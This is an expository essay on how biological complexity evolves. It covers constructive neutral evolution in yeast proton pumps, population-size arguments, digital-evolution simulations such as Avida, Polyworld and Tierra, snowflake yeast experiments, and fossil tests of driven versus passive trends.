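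Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated at least 800 million years ago. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues inferred the ancestral protein from 139 present-day relatives, then made its gene and put it into yeast cells lacking one or more of the modern proteins. Such cells cannot grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride. The ancestral protein restored growth in cells lacking either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly restored it in cells lacking both. Together with the reconstructed ancestor of Vma16, it also worked in cells lacking all three. The older ring, made of two kinds of protein instead of three, could therefore do the job of the modern one, at least under these conditions.

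The experiments also showed how the third protein became necessary. The ancestral protein could sit on either side of Vma16. After the duplication, the line leading to Vma3 lost the ability to fit on one side, and the line leading to Vma11 lost the ability to fit on the other side or with a neighbouring Vma3. Each copy could still fill the place the other had lost, so the ring kept working, but only with both copies.

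These losses did not require unlikely mutations. The two lines had accumulated 25 and 31 changes to their proteins, but Finnigan and colleagues found that one change from each was enough to reproduce most of the effect in the ancestral protein. One abolished its ability to act as Vma3, and the other greatly reduced its ability to act as Vma11. Mutations that damage an existing function are far more common than mutations that create a new one, so complexity can easily increase this way. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that led to a similar split. This is what one would expect if the route is easy, but also if specialised copies were repeatedly useful.

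A similar process may be much more widespread. Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups even when the grouping has no known function. Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues explained this in 2020 with a ratchet based on hydrophobic (water-repelling) building blocks. On a protein's exposed surface, these often make it unstable or cause it to clump with others. Where two proteins meet, the surface is hidden from water, so hydrophobic building blocks do no harm there. Mutations keep adding them until neither protein can function well alone.

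The researchers reconstructed ancient hormone receptors and found a contact surface that had lasted for hundreds of millions of years without detectably contributing to the receptors' function. Most of the hundreds of families of grouped proteins in a database showed signs of the same ratchet. In UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, Hochberg suggests that cells have probably accumulated a huge number of such groupings, many of which never did anything useful.

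In all these cases, selection only prevents loss. It removes yeast whose pumps fail and proteins that clump, and so preserves whatever parts the cell has come to need. It may never have favoured the more complex arrangement over the simpler one.

### The two neutral theories in a simulation

*Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) compared the two theories using a simulated game in which a team fights fixed opponents on a grid. Each gene encodes the moves and attacks of one team member. Walsh first evolved a single gene that achieved the maximum score. After that, each reproduction had a 1 per cent chance of adding a gene and an equal chance of removing one. In the zero-force version, every offspring survived regardless of its score. In the constructive neutral version, offspring survived only if they scored at least as well as their parent. Walsh ran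 64 trials of each version under 24 sets of conditions and compared them after 4,096 generations.

The number of genes rose even without selection. Gould's argument partly explains this, because a team cannot have fewer than one gene. With equal chances of gain and loss, the average should reach between seven and eight genes by the end. In most conditions selection led to fewer genes than this, typically where team members could hit each other, because extra members were then more likely to get in the way.

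Many of those genes may be redundant, so Walsh also counted the essential ones, whose removal lowers the team's score. By this measure, selection never produced less complexity than evolution without selection, and in some conditions it produced more. Often the team members simply came to share the work, much as the proteins of the fungal ring do.

In a few conditions, teams came to depend on extra members in a stranger way. Extra members ended the fight sooner, so members never reached the last moves on their lists. Mutations could turn those moves into attacks on teammates without affecting the score. If the team then lost a member, the fight lasted longer and those attacks began, sometimes lowering the team's score by more than the maximum possible score. Like RNA editing, the extra member became indispensable because it had masked harmful mutations.

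Those teams also tended to have more genes than successful teams that Walsh generated at random. This matters because aimless wandering among working teams can alone raise the number of genes, since there are more ways to build a large working team than a small one when extra members make no difference. In these few conditions, however, working teams became rarer as genes were added, and the number of genes still rose further than wandering would explain, which points to a ratchet.

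The simulation shows that preventing loss can either keep complexity low or stop it from falling, depending on how the parts interfere. Each population had only one member, so there was no competition, and carrying extra genes did not itself reduce fitness. Larger teams were also more easily damaged by mutation and no better at adapting to new opponents, so selection in a large population might have favoured smaller teams.

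### Lynch's argument from small populations

Complexity can also build up when it is slightly harmful. The geneticist Michael Lynch has argued that much of the genomic complexity of animals and plants arose this way, because their populations were too small for selection to prevent it. The relevant number is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would experience the same amount of drift. It is usually well below the actual number of individuals.

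A variant spreading by drift takes on the order of N generations to take over a population, where N is the effective population size. If the variant reduces fitness by s each generation, selection's total effect over that time is roughly N × s. Selection therefore makes little difference to whether a harmful variant spreads when s is well below 1/N.

A variant with a disadvantage (s) of 10^-6 leaves one fewer surviving offspring per million. N × s is 100 in a population (N) of 10^8 and 0.01 in a population of 10^4. For organisms with one copy of each gene, a standard formula gives the variant's chance of taking over, relative to that of a variant with no disadvantage, as 2Ns/(e^(2Ns) − 1). This ratio is 99 per cent in the small population, so the disadvantage hardly matters. In the large population it is about 3 × 10^-85, so the variant will practically never take over.

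If a small population acquires 10,000 changes that each lower fitness by about one part in a million, and their effects multiply, its fitness falls by about 1 per cent, even though selection could hardly act on any one of them.

Lynch applied this reasoning to introns, stretches of DNA within genes that the cell has to cut out of the RNA copy. An intron adds places where a mutation can do damage. Suppose that cutting it out correctly depends on 25 DNA letters, each of which mutates once in 100 million generations. Carriers of the intron then lose about one offspring in 4 million to these mutations, so the intron can spread by drift in populations well below 4 million but not in much larger ones. Estimates of effective population size are often around 10^8 for free-living bacteria and 10^4 to 10^5 for large animals. These estimates fit the abundance of introns in animals and their rarity in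 bacteria.

Constructive neutral evolution depends on population size for the same reason. Making a surplus enzyme takes energy, and in a very large population even that small disadvantage could lead selection to eliminate the enzyme before the cell came to need it.

Weak selection does not guarantee that genomes grow, however, because mutation may remove more DNA than it adds. Bacteria that live inside insect cells have small effective populations, but their genomes have shrunk because deletions are more common than insertions in bacteria. Lynch's argument explains why small populations fail to remove slightly harmful additions, but those additions still have to arise often enough for the genome to grow.

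### The adaptationist reply

Biologists who give selection a larger role can reply that failing to find a benefit does not show that there was none. Laboratory experiments seldom detect differences in fitness much smaller than one in a thousand, whereas in a population of 10^8, selection can act on a benefit of one in ten million. The yeast experiments tested growth in only a few conditions. Finnigan and colleagues accept that specialised proteins may have raised fitness. Consistent with this, the mutation that stopped the ancestral protein from acting as Vma3 also made it better at acting as Vma11. But they found no sign that Vma11 had gained a new function, and their experiments show that simple losses are enough to explain why fungi need it.

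The case for neutral evolution is weaker where nobody has reconstructed the earlier stages. Biochemist David Speijer told Quanta Magazine that the fungal pump is a convincing example, but that selection may have played a part in RNA editing even if the result looks pointless. According to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, researchers have not agreed on how much neutral processes and selection each explain the rise in maximum complexity, and the two may matter at different scales.

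Neutral processes also don't explain well why parts work together to do something new. Accidents can make parts different or make a cell dependent on those parts, but an organ such as an eye requires cumulative selection. Gray, McShea and Brandon all accept that selection is needed for adaptations like this. McShea suggests that neutral differences supply material for selection to use.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, may have evolved in this way. It has four subunits, and reconstructions of its ancestors indicate that an earlier form had two. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* explains that the first pairing may have been neutral. But when two pairs joined, the new protein immediately gained useful properties, including cooperation between subunits, in which binding oxygen at one site makes binding at the others easier.

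## When selection favours complex forms and when it favours simple ones

Haemoglobin's subunits work better together than apart, so selection can preserve the larger protein for its function. But even useful parts take energy to build and run, they can interfere with each other, and mutations can break them. Selection favours adding a part when its benefit in the current environment outweighs these drawbacks, and losing it when the drawbacks are greater.

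Respiration with oxygen is a case where complexity is an advantage. It needs a longer chain of reactions than fermentation, but it yields up to 36 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, from one molecule of glucose, while fermentation yields two. Miconi (2008) points out in *Evolution and Complexity* that organisms that cannot use oxygen once dominated life and now have a secondary role. But fermenters can sometimes outcompete organisms that respire with oxygen, because they use up the food faster. The advantage of regulating body temperature is less clear. Birds and mammals use complex mechanisms to keep their temperature constant, but insects, which mostly lack these mechanisms, far exceed them in diversity and total weight.

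### Giving repeated parts different jobs

Many animals have several copies of the same part, so one copy can take on a new job while the others keep doing the old one. Mantis shrimps strike prey with one pair of limbs that evolved into clubs or spears, and use other limbs for walking and handling food. But some jobs need many limbs at once, and a crustacean that swims by beating several pairs in sequence would gain little from having one excellent pair.

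Butterworth and colleagues include both sorts of job in a mathematical model of an animal with five pairs of legs, which it uses to move, gather food and eat. Each pair has a total capacity of 1 to divide among these jobs, so a pair that gets better at one gets worse at another. The scores for moving and eating are averages over all five pairs. The score for gathering is that of the best pair, because one good pair of claws is enough. The animal needs all three jobs to survive, so its fitness equals its lowest score.

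At first, the way the animal develops forces all five pairs to be identical. The best arrangement gives each job a third of every pair's capacity, for a fitness of 1/3. Then a mutation lets the front pair evolve separately. If the front pair takes over the gathering, the other four can put all their capacity into moving and eating, and fitness can reach 5/11, or about 0.455.

Evolution can also go the other way if the four rear pairs happen to become better at gathering first. Selection then favours a front pair that only moves and eats. All four rear pairs have claws, though one pair would be enough, and fitness cannot exceed 5/14, or about 0.357. To reach the better arrangement, the front pair would have to develop claws before the rear pairs could lose theirs. Selection prevents this change because fitness would fall back to 1/3 partway through, when all five pairs gathered equally well.

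The lineage can escape if another mutation frees a second pair. If that pair takes over the gathering, fitness can rise to 0.455. If the three pairs that are still tied together keep gathering, fitness rises only to 0.385 and the lineage is stuck again. If k identical pairs each put a capacity of g into gathering, the five pairs have 5 − kg left to split between moving and eating, so the average score for each of those jobs is (5 − kg)/10. Fitness is highest when this score equals g, so g = 5/(10 + k).

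The table shows the highest fitness available to a lineage that takes the better route at the first opportunity and to one that takes the poorer route every time.

| Sets of legs that can evolve separately | Better route at once | Poorer route every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.385 |
| 4 | 0.455 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Both lineages end up equally fit, but the unlucky one needs five separately evolving pairs, while the lucky one needs only two sets. Butterworth and colleagues call the unlucky lineage's climb the driven mode. Releasing each constraint allows higher fitness, so structural and functional complexity rise together.

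The lucky lineage enters what they call the entropic mode after its first release. Further releases cannot raise its fitness, but they increase the number of equally fit bodies it could have. One pair of legs can do more of the moving and another more of the eating, as long as the totals stay the same. Most of these bodies have legs that differ, so random change tends to make the animal more complex without improving it, much as the zero-force law predicts. The lineage would lose fitness if its complexity fell below two sets of legs, so it has a lower limit like the wall in Gould's argument.

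Selection adds complexity faster than drift, so the model predicts that lineages with a poor start will become complex sooner than their relatives but acquire the best adaptation later. Butterworth and colleagues do not test these predictions on real animals. Their model assumes that complexity does not significantly reduce fitness and that freeing one pair of legs has no side effects. In real animals, the same genes often shape several limbs, so a mutation that frees one pair may harm others. In a large population, even a tiny reduction in fitness from added complexity could stop the entropic mode.

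### Whether the steps towards complexity are useful

The legs in the model can improve gradually, but some functions do not work until many parts are in place. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a system called Avida to study how such functions evolve. In Avida, small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population had 3,600 programs, all descended from an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing.

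A program ran faster if it could perform any of nine logic functions. The easiest doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks every position where they agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They varied which functions increased a program's speed and counted how many populations evolved EQU.

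| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 per cent) |
| EQU and six or seven others | 360 | 124 (34 per cent) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary. The second row combines 36 sets of rewards, each leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once under every set. The gap between 46 and 34 per cent could be due to chance. But when only EQU earned a reward, it never evolved, even though those populations generated more different programs on average (about 21 million, against 12 million with all nine rewards). They could generate more because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

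The researchers traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability. The program had 60 instructions by then, and EQU needed 35 of them, 22 of which also served simpler functions.

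Lenski and colleagues rewarded functions that lead up to EQU, which a sceptic could say biased the experiment towards it. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their control, which rewarded only EQU, shows what happens without them. The researchers also didn't build in the solution, because the rewards depended only on a program's output and the populations found many different ways to produce it. The experiment doesn't show how often natural environments reward the intermediate stages of a complex organ.

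Salthe, in *Natural Selection in Relation to Complexity* (2008), objects that the programs did not become more complex. Their fitness has two components, how efficiently they copy themselves and how fast they gain energy, and neither can become more complex. Salthe regards the logic functions as only additional genes. The controls do not settle this, because the answer depends on the definition of complexity, and Salthe concedes that some definitions would count the change as an increase. Functional complexity certainly rose, since the ancestor performed no logic functions and its descendant had dozens of instructions that had to work together.

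Salthe describes such simulations as complex frameworks that allow simple rules to produce complicated results. The controls fit this description, because the same software produced EQU under some reward schemes and never under another. Avida also gave programs processing time in proportion to their length, which offset much of the extra processing needed to copy a longer program. The rewards ended with the ninth function, so the environment did not favour further complexity after that.

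### Polyworld with selection switched off

Selection may raise complexity at first and then stop raising it. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) tested this in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* using Polyworld, a simulated world whose inhabitants use small neural networks to see, eat, fight and mate. Genes set each network's structure and how fast it learns.

The researchers ran ten simulations with selection and then repeated each one without it. Whenever an agent was born in the original run, two randomly chosen agents produced one in the repeat, and whenever an agent died in the original, a random agent died in the repeat. The population sizes therefore matched exactly, and the amount of mutation was comparable, but an agent's behaviour in the repeat no longer affected its chance of surviving or reproducing.

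They measured how much the units in each network did different things while still influencing each other. This measure, called neural complexity, is the information in the whole network's activity minus the information in each unit's activity that the other units do not predict. It is zero when all the units are independent and low when they all do the same thing.

For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. The founders had nearly the smallest possible brains and would have died out without improvements. Complexity then levelled off in most of the runs with selection, and by about step 7,000 the runs without selection had overtaken them. The runs without selection stayed ahead until the end at step 30,000, or roughly 400 generations, when their average complexity was about 0.33, against 0.275 with selection. Yaeger and colleagues conclude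 that the populations under selection had evolved a good enough solution, and that selection then removed most changes to it.

Three of the ten populations became more complex again late in the run, apparently because a new behaviour spread, so a plateau need not be permanent. The runs without selection also levelled off, but only because random mutation had left each gene's ones and zeros about evenly mixed. Selecting directly for neural complexity raised it to about 0.9, but the agents mostly spun around, which would have helped them little under ordinary selection.

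### Contests between species

Polyworld's physical environment was simple and changed little. Other species can make an environment more demanding as they evolve. If a parasite evolves a way past its host's defences, selection favours hosts with new defences, and then parasites that can overcome those. Biologists call this an arms race, and many have expected it to make both sides more complex.

In 2014 Luis Zaman and colleagues tested the idea by adding parasites to Avida. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one logic function, so hosts could escape by performing only functions that the parasites had not yet evolved. These functions tended to be harder, and hosts that evolved with parasites came to perform more complex functions than hosts that evolved alone.

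Miconi doubts that this is the general rule, because the best response to a complex opponent may be a simple one. In computer experiments, simple opponents often defeat promising complex ones by exploiting a single weakness. The two sides can also reach a stalemate, in which neither gains by changing, or a cycle. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three types, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third. The types rise and fall in frequency, but the contest does not make any of them steadily more complex.

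Competition within a species may also favour complexity. Brains use so much energy that large ones are unlikely to evolve without a benefit. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates living in larger groups have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and Miconi considers this a clear case of social competition driving complexity. But in 2017 a larger analysis by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did, which makes the case less clear.

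### When individuals join into larger ones

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of transitions, including some in which separate individuals joined into larger ones. After such a transition, units that once reproduced on their own can reproduce only as parts of the whole, which adds a level of nesting. The units may be different, as when bacteria living inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy. They may also be alike, as when the descendants of a single cell stay together and form a body. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that forming a body this way requires networks of communication between cells and ways to switch on the genes each cell needs for its role.

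Selection acts on both a whole and the units that make it up, and it can favour opposite traits at the two levels. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (2025) gives cancer as an example. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster spreads within the body but makes the body less likely to survive. Over time, such mutations appear in brief surges and then die out with the groups that carry them. If competition within the groups is strong enough, the larger individual may never become established.

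Some cancers have even reversed the transition to multicellular life. Tumour cells in dogs and Tasmanian devils have evolved to pass from one animal to another and now live as single-celled parasites. Miconi notes that the dog tumour has lasted for at least several centuries, so a lineage descended from mammals has succeeded by becoming far simpler.

Researchers have studied the first steps of the opposite change in yeast. Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells, but when it loses the gene *ACE2*, new cells stay attached to their parents and form branching clusters known as snowflake yeast. Clusters reproduce when a branch breaks off. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains why this shape limits conflict between cells. All the cells in a broken-off branch descend from the one at its base, so they are usually genetically identical apart from new mutations.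 A new mutation soon ends up in a cluster where every cell carries it, and selection can then act on its effect on the whole cluster.

William Ratcliff's group at Georgia Tech has been selecting snowflake yeast for larger size. Every day the researchers let the yeast clusters sink through liquid and keep those that settle fastest. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten populations after 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. Five of the populations could not use oxygen, and by day 600 their clusters had become about 20,000 times larger and were visible to the naked eye. The other five could use oxygen, but their clusters had grown only about sixfold because oxygen did not reach far enough into them.

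All ten populations doubled their genomes. The ancestor had two copies of each chromosome, but cells with four copies were the majority by day 50 and had taken over by day 100. Cells with doubled genomes are larger and longer, so they form larger clusters. When Tong and colleagues engineered such cells and made them compete with the original type, selection for fast settling raised their share from 53 to 82 per cent in three days.

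The researchers then reversed the selection by growing 40 populations from day-1,000 yeast on a solid surface, which favours small clusters. Within 70 days, 22 had lost some of their extra DNA, and nine were back to about the original amount. The doubled genome had therefore lasted for nearly 5,000 generations because selection for size maintained it.

A doubled genome mostly contains more copies of the same parts. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, the clusters also became about 10,000 times tougher as their cells packed less tightly, their bonds grew stronger and their branches became entangled. But they still have no specialised cell types. The biologist John Tyler Bonner argued that selection for larger bodies indirectly selects for complexity, because large bodies need more division of labour. In this experiment, selection for size has so far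 produced a large body without much division of labour.

*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible reason. Diffusion should be too slow to feed a cluster much wider than 50 micrometres, yet clusters more than ten times wider kept growing exponentially. Fermentation makes the surrounding liquid less dense, so it rises, and fresh liquid flows in from the sides. This effect needs no special adaptation and appears only above a certain size. The flow stopped when the researchers broke large clusters into small enough pieces, and started when they put small clusters together. The flow made it easier for large clusters to get nutrients, which may also have reduced the benefit of evolving a transport system.

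The experiment can show what follows once larger size is an advantage, but it reveals little about why size was an advantage in nature. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selection for fast settling is not meant to imitate any particular natural environment. Larger size might have helped clusters escape predators, but clusters may also spread without any benefit from their size. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reports that among yeast lacking a gene that controls when cells begin to divide, the snowflake form outcompeted single cells even though the researchers did not select for size. Multicellularity may therefore sometimes have spread as a side effect of selection on the timing of cell division.

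### When selection removes parts

In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's group took the RNA genome of a virus that infects bacteria and put it in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, allowing less and less time for copying. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. In the tube it no longer had to infect bacteria or make a protein coat, so the genes for those tasks only slowed copying. If copying time is proportional to length, the shortened RNA could be copied almost six times while the original was copied once.

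The ecologist Thomas Ray found something similar in Tierra, a forerunner of Avida that began running in 1990. Ray started with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used the code of neighbouring programs instead. When Ray's settings favoured small programs, the shortest that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and reproduced nearly six times as fast as the ancestor.

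In Tierra, individual programs could get shorter while the relationships between them became more complicated. Some hosts became resistant to parasites, and others caused parasites to copy the hosts' code. Some programs also evolved a more intricate copying routine, which copied three instructions per pass instead of one.

Parasites in nature also lose functions that their hosts provide. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects people, has about 500 genes, while *E. coli* has over 4,000. Such bacteria lose unneeded genes partly through drift and frequent deletions, so the loss does not necessarily mean that selection favoured a smaller genome. Animals simplify for other reasons too. Dust mites are so small that they have lost their stomachs, and Miconi describes how they digest food outside the body and eat the same piece several times.

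Drift is a less convincing explanation for the small genome of *Pelagibacter*, a free-living bacterium that is among the most abundant organisms in the ocean. It has about 1,350 genes and hardly any DNA between them. DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in much of the open ocean, so a cell with a smaller genome needs less of both. In an enormous population, selection can act on even a very small advantage.

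A free-living microbe can also lose a gene if its neighbours still perform the gene's function. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* has no gene for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down harmful hydrogen peroxide, and depends on other microbes to remove the peroxide from the water. In 2012 Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed that many microbes evolve this way, and called the idea the Black Queen hypothesis. Losing a gene saves the cell some resources, but some members of the community have to keep it. Selection for simpler cells can therefore make a community more interdependent.

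### Too complex for the environment

Francis Heylighen, a researcher on complex systems, argued that selection should favour organisms that can respond to more kinds of disturbance, and that this requires more complexity. Miconi replied that organisms can often ignore a disturbance or stop depending on whatever it affects. Beetles are simpler than chimpanzees but can probably survive in more situations.

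Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, argue that selection can favour only as much complexity as the environment requires, even when extra complexity takes no extra resources to maintain. They start from an exact mathematical parallel between selection and Bayesian learning. A type's new share of the population is proportional to its old share times its fitness, just as a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the evidence.

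A learner that considers very flexible hypotheses can always find one that fits the latest data well, but that hypothesis may only be fitting noise. If so, it will predict the next data badly, a problem known as overfitting. Bayesian learning limits overfitting without an explicit penalty for complexity, because a flexible family of hypotheses spreads its probability over many possible patterns, most of which do not match the data.

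A made-up example shows how the same thing happens in evolution. Suppose a simple type has a fitness of 2 every year. A complex class contains ten equally common types, each with a fitness of 5 in one kind of year, a different kind for each type, and 1 in the other nine. In any year, the fittest individuals are complex. But the average fitness of the complex class is only (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4, so the simple type makes up a larger share of the population the next year. By then, a different complex type is probably the fittest, and the one that just became more common does badly.

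Rappeport and Nitzan express this growth as the fitness of the class's best type multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is that type's share of the class before selection divided by its share afterwards. In the example, the share rises from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent, so the factor is 0.28, and 5 × 0.28 gives the same 1.4. The factor is low when a class keeps shifting to a new best type.

In one set of simulations, organisms followed rules that turned cues such as temperature into traits. A rule's complexity was its number of adjustable parameters, and the environment's complexity was the number of parameters in the best rule for it. The fittest type in a given generation usually came from the most complex class of rules, but over 1,000 generations the class that matched the environment's complexity tended to win. Simpler classes often led at first because their members did less badly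 on average. Frequent changes in the environment favoured lower complexity.

The simulations included only selection among types that existed from the start, so they do not show whether mutation could have produced the best type. The argument is also about rules for responding to an environment, and an extra pair of legs or another type of cell does not necessarily make an organism more likely to overfit. The environment's complexity is not entirely fixed either, since an organism that changes its food or habitat also changes what it has to respond to.

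### Miconi's conditions for a lasting rise

Maximum complexity can keep rising even if selection has no general preference for complex forms. Miconi proposes three conditions for a sustained rise in maximum functional complexity:

1. Variation must be able to produce useful designs of any complexity.
2. Selection must not impose a ceiling on functional complexity.
3. At any time, more of the possible changes to existing designs must lead to successful designs at least as complex as the current maximum than to designs that would make their own starting points fail.

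The third condition matters because evolution can get stuck at a fitness valley or find no useful steps towards a complex design, as happened with the EQU function when Avida rewarded nothing else. Even if useful steps exist, a new competitor or parasite may eliminate an intermediate form before anything more complex evolves from it.

Miconi calls Darwinian evolution a double-edged sword because building on earlier successes lets it reach complex forms but can also confine it to simple ones. Random search would not get stuck in this way, but it is far too slow.

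The first two conditions are fairly easy to check in a computer model. Avida, for example, does not allow an unlimited rise in complexity because it rewards only nine functions. The third condition is much harder to apply to living things, since nobody can list all the possible changes to a species and work out how each would affect its competitors. It also counts all possible changes equally, although mutation produces some far more often than others. It does predict that a rise can end without any change in how selection works. One simple, efficient new competitor could end it by making the more complex forms around it fail.

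## What the animal record shows about trends in complexity

Selection, drift and mutation can each make animals more complex or simpler, so no one can tell from theory alone which of these has happened in most lineages. A few researchers have tried to find out by measuring fossils and living animals. Most of their evidence comes from spines and limbs, because in a row of similar parts they can count the kinds and measure how much the parts differ.

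### Three tests for a driven trend

McShea set out three ways to tell a driven trend from a passive one. One is to check whether minimum complexity rises while the group is gaining species, which suggests a driven trend. But Gregory points out that if simple lineages happen to die out and more complex ones replace them, the minimum, average and maximum can all rise without any tendency for complexity to increase within lineages.

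Comparing ancestors with their descendants avoids this problem, since it counts the changes within each lineage. But researchers can rarely tell from fossils which species was the ancestor of which, so they use substitutes, such as an earlier member of the same group, a relative that seems to have changed little, or an ancestor estimated from a family tree.

The subclade test uses species from a single time, so it doesn't require data on ancestors. Either kind of trend can leave a group with many simple species and a long tail of complex ones. If the tail formed because lineages spread away from a lower limit, the species in a subgroup far from that limit should be distributed roughly symmetrically around the subgroup's average. If the trend was driven, the subgroup should have a long upper tail too.

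Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, turned this idea into a way of dividing a trend into a passive and a driven portion. Let x be the complexity of a species and M the average over all species. Each smaller group has n species, with an average of m and a variance of v. The sum of (x − M)³ measures how lopsided the whole distribution is, and it splits exactly into three parts:

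Σ(x − M)³ = Σ(x − m)³ + Σ n(m − M)³ + 3 Σ n v(m − M)

The sum of (x − m)³ measures the lopsidedness within the smaller groups, which counts as driven. The rest of the lopsidedness counts as passive and arises from where the groups' averages lie and from any tendency for the more complex groups to be more spread out.

Suppose one group has species with 1, 2 and 3 kinds of part, and another has species with 2, 6 and 10. The combined distribution has a long upper tail, and the cubed deviations from the overall average of 4 add up to 180. Each group is symmetrical, and their averages of 2 and 6 are equally far from 4. All of the skew therefore comes from the wider spread of the more complex group, and the test would class the trend as entirely passive.

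The test can also miss a driven trend. If every lineage in a group gained parts at the same average rate, the group's whole distribution of part counts would shift upwards without developing a tail.

### Spines and limbs gave different answers

In most fish, the vertebrae are nearly alike along the spine, whereas a mammal's vary considerably. The maximum complexity of the spine has therefore risen since the first fish, and the average almost certainly has too. The minimum has stayed at about the level of fish, which doesn't settle whether selection produced the increase, so McShea also compared descendants with their ancestors.

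According to The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*, McShea used six kinds of measurement to compare the spines of about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes and whales, with those of their ancestors. Most lineages showed no significant change in complexity. In the few that did, decreases were as common as increases, which suggests a passive trend. But with so few significant changes, the comparison could have missed a moderate bias.

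In 1974 J. L. Cisne published counts of the leg types in free-living aquatic arthropods from early in their history onward. The average and maximum rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a time, which McShea took as a sign of a driven trend.

Results from other groups were also mixed. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, the edges of the shell's internal walls became more intricately folded on average over the first half of the group's history, then slightly less so. The share of sponges that grow as colonies rose, while the share of corals that do so fell. In 1996 McShea found a rise in complexity in most of the groups studied by then, but he considered the sample too small for a general conclusion and recommended "an emphatic agnosticism".

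The strongest evidence for a driven trend comes from *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills, 2008), which measured how many types of limb crustaceans have and how much those limbs differ. Complexity increased over time among 66 free-living orders and similar groups in the fossil record. The paper also paired extinct crustaceans from the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, with living relatives. In 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure, the living animals were more complex. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

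Part of the overall rise came from complex groups replacing simple ones. New groups tended to have more types of limb than the average at the time, and groups that died out tended to have more limbs of the same type. But replacement cannot explain why complexity rose separately in nearly every one of these pairs.

### Mammal spines, with and without fossils

McShea found no bias toward greater complexity in the mammals he studied, yet mammals have more varied vertebrae than fish or lizards, so their spines must have become more complex at some point. In *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) looked for this increase in synapsids, the group containing mammals and their extinct relatives. They took up to 15 measurements of each vertebra in 35 living mammals and 15 unusually complete fossils, and compared seven models of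 how the spine evolved.

One model was a random walk, and another added a steady upward trend. In several others, complexity still varied randomly but tended to return to an optimum. The expected rate of change in these models is α(θ − x), where x is the current complexity, θ is the optimum and α is the strength of the pull towards it. A step happens when θ changes at some point in the family tree.

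The best model had two steps, and the random walk and the steady trend came last. The larger step was in the cynodonts, the group that includes mammals and their closest extinct relatives, more than 250 million years ago. A smaller one followed in the Cretaceous, in a group of placental mammals that now includes horses, antelopes and rabbits. Vertebrae became more different from each other overall but more similar to their immediate neighbours. This similarity lowered one of the three complexity measures at the first step, because McShea had counted irregularity along the spine as part of its complexity.

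Jones and colleagues suggest that the steps came from selection for stamina. Lizards use some of the same trunk muscles for running and breathing, which makes it hard to do both at once. A muscular diaphragm freed mammals from this conflict, so different parts of the spine could specialise. Among living mammals, species with higher resting metabolic rates have more complex spines, but after allowing for relatedness, metabolic rate explains only about 13 per cent of the variation.

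The case for steps is weaker than the ranking of the models suggests. Jones and colleagues placed the two steps using their own earlier analysis of how much synapsid vertebrae differ, and they reused measurements from that work. This gave the winning model an advantage. Their random walk also had no lower limit, so its failure does not rule out Gould's explanation, which depends on one. They also left out whales and other highly specialised swimmers and flyers, some of which have lost much of the variety in their vertebrae.

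A trend that happens in steps can also be driven. If large steps are rare but usually increase complexity, McShea would call the trend driven, because change is still biased towards increase. Two steps are too few to show such a bias, since both would be increases a quarter of the time even if increases and decreases were equally likely.

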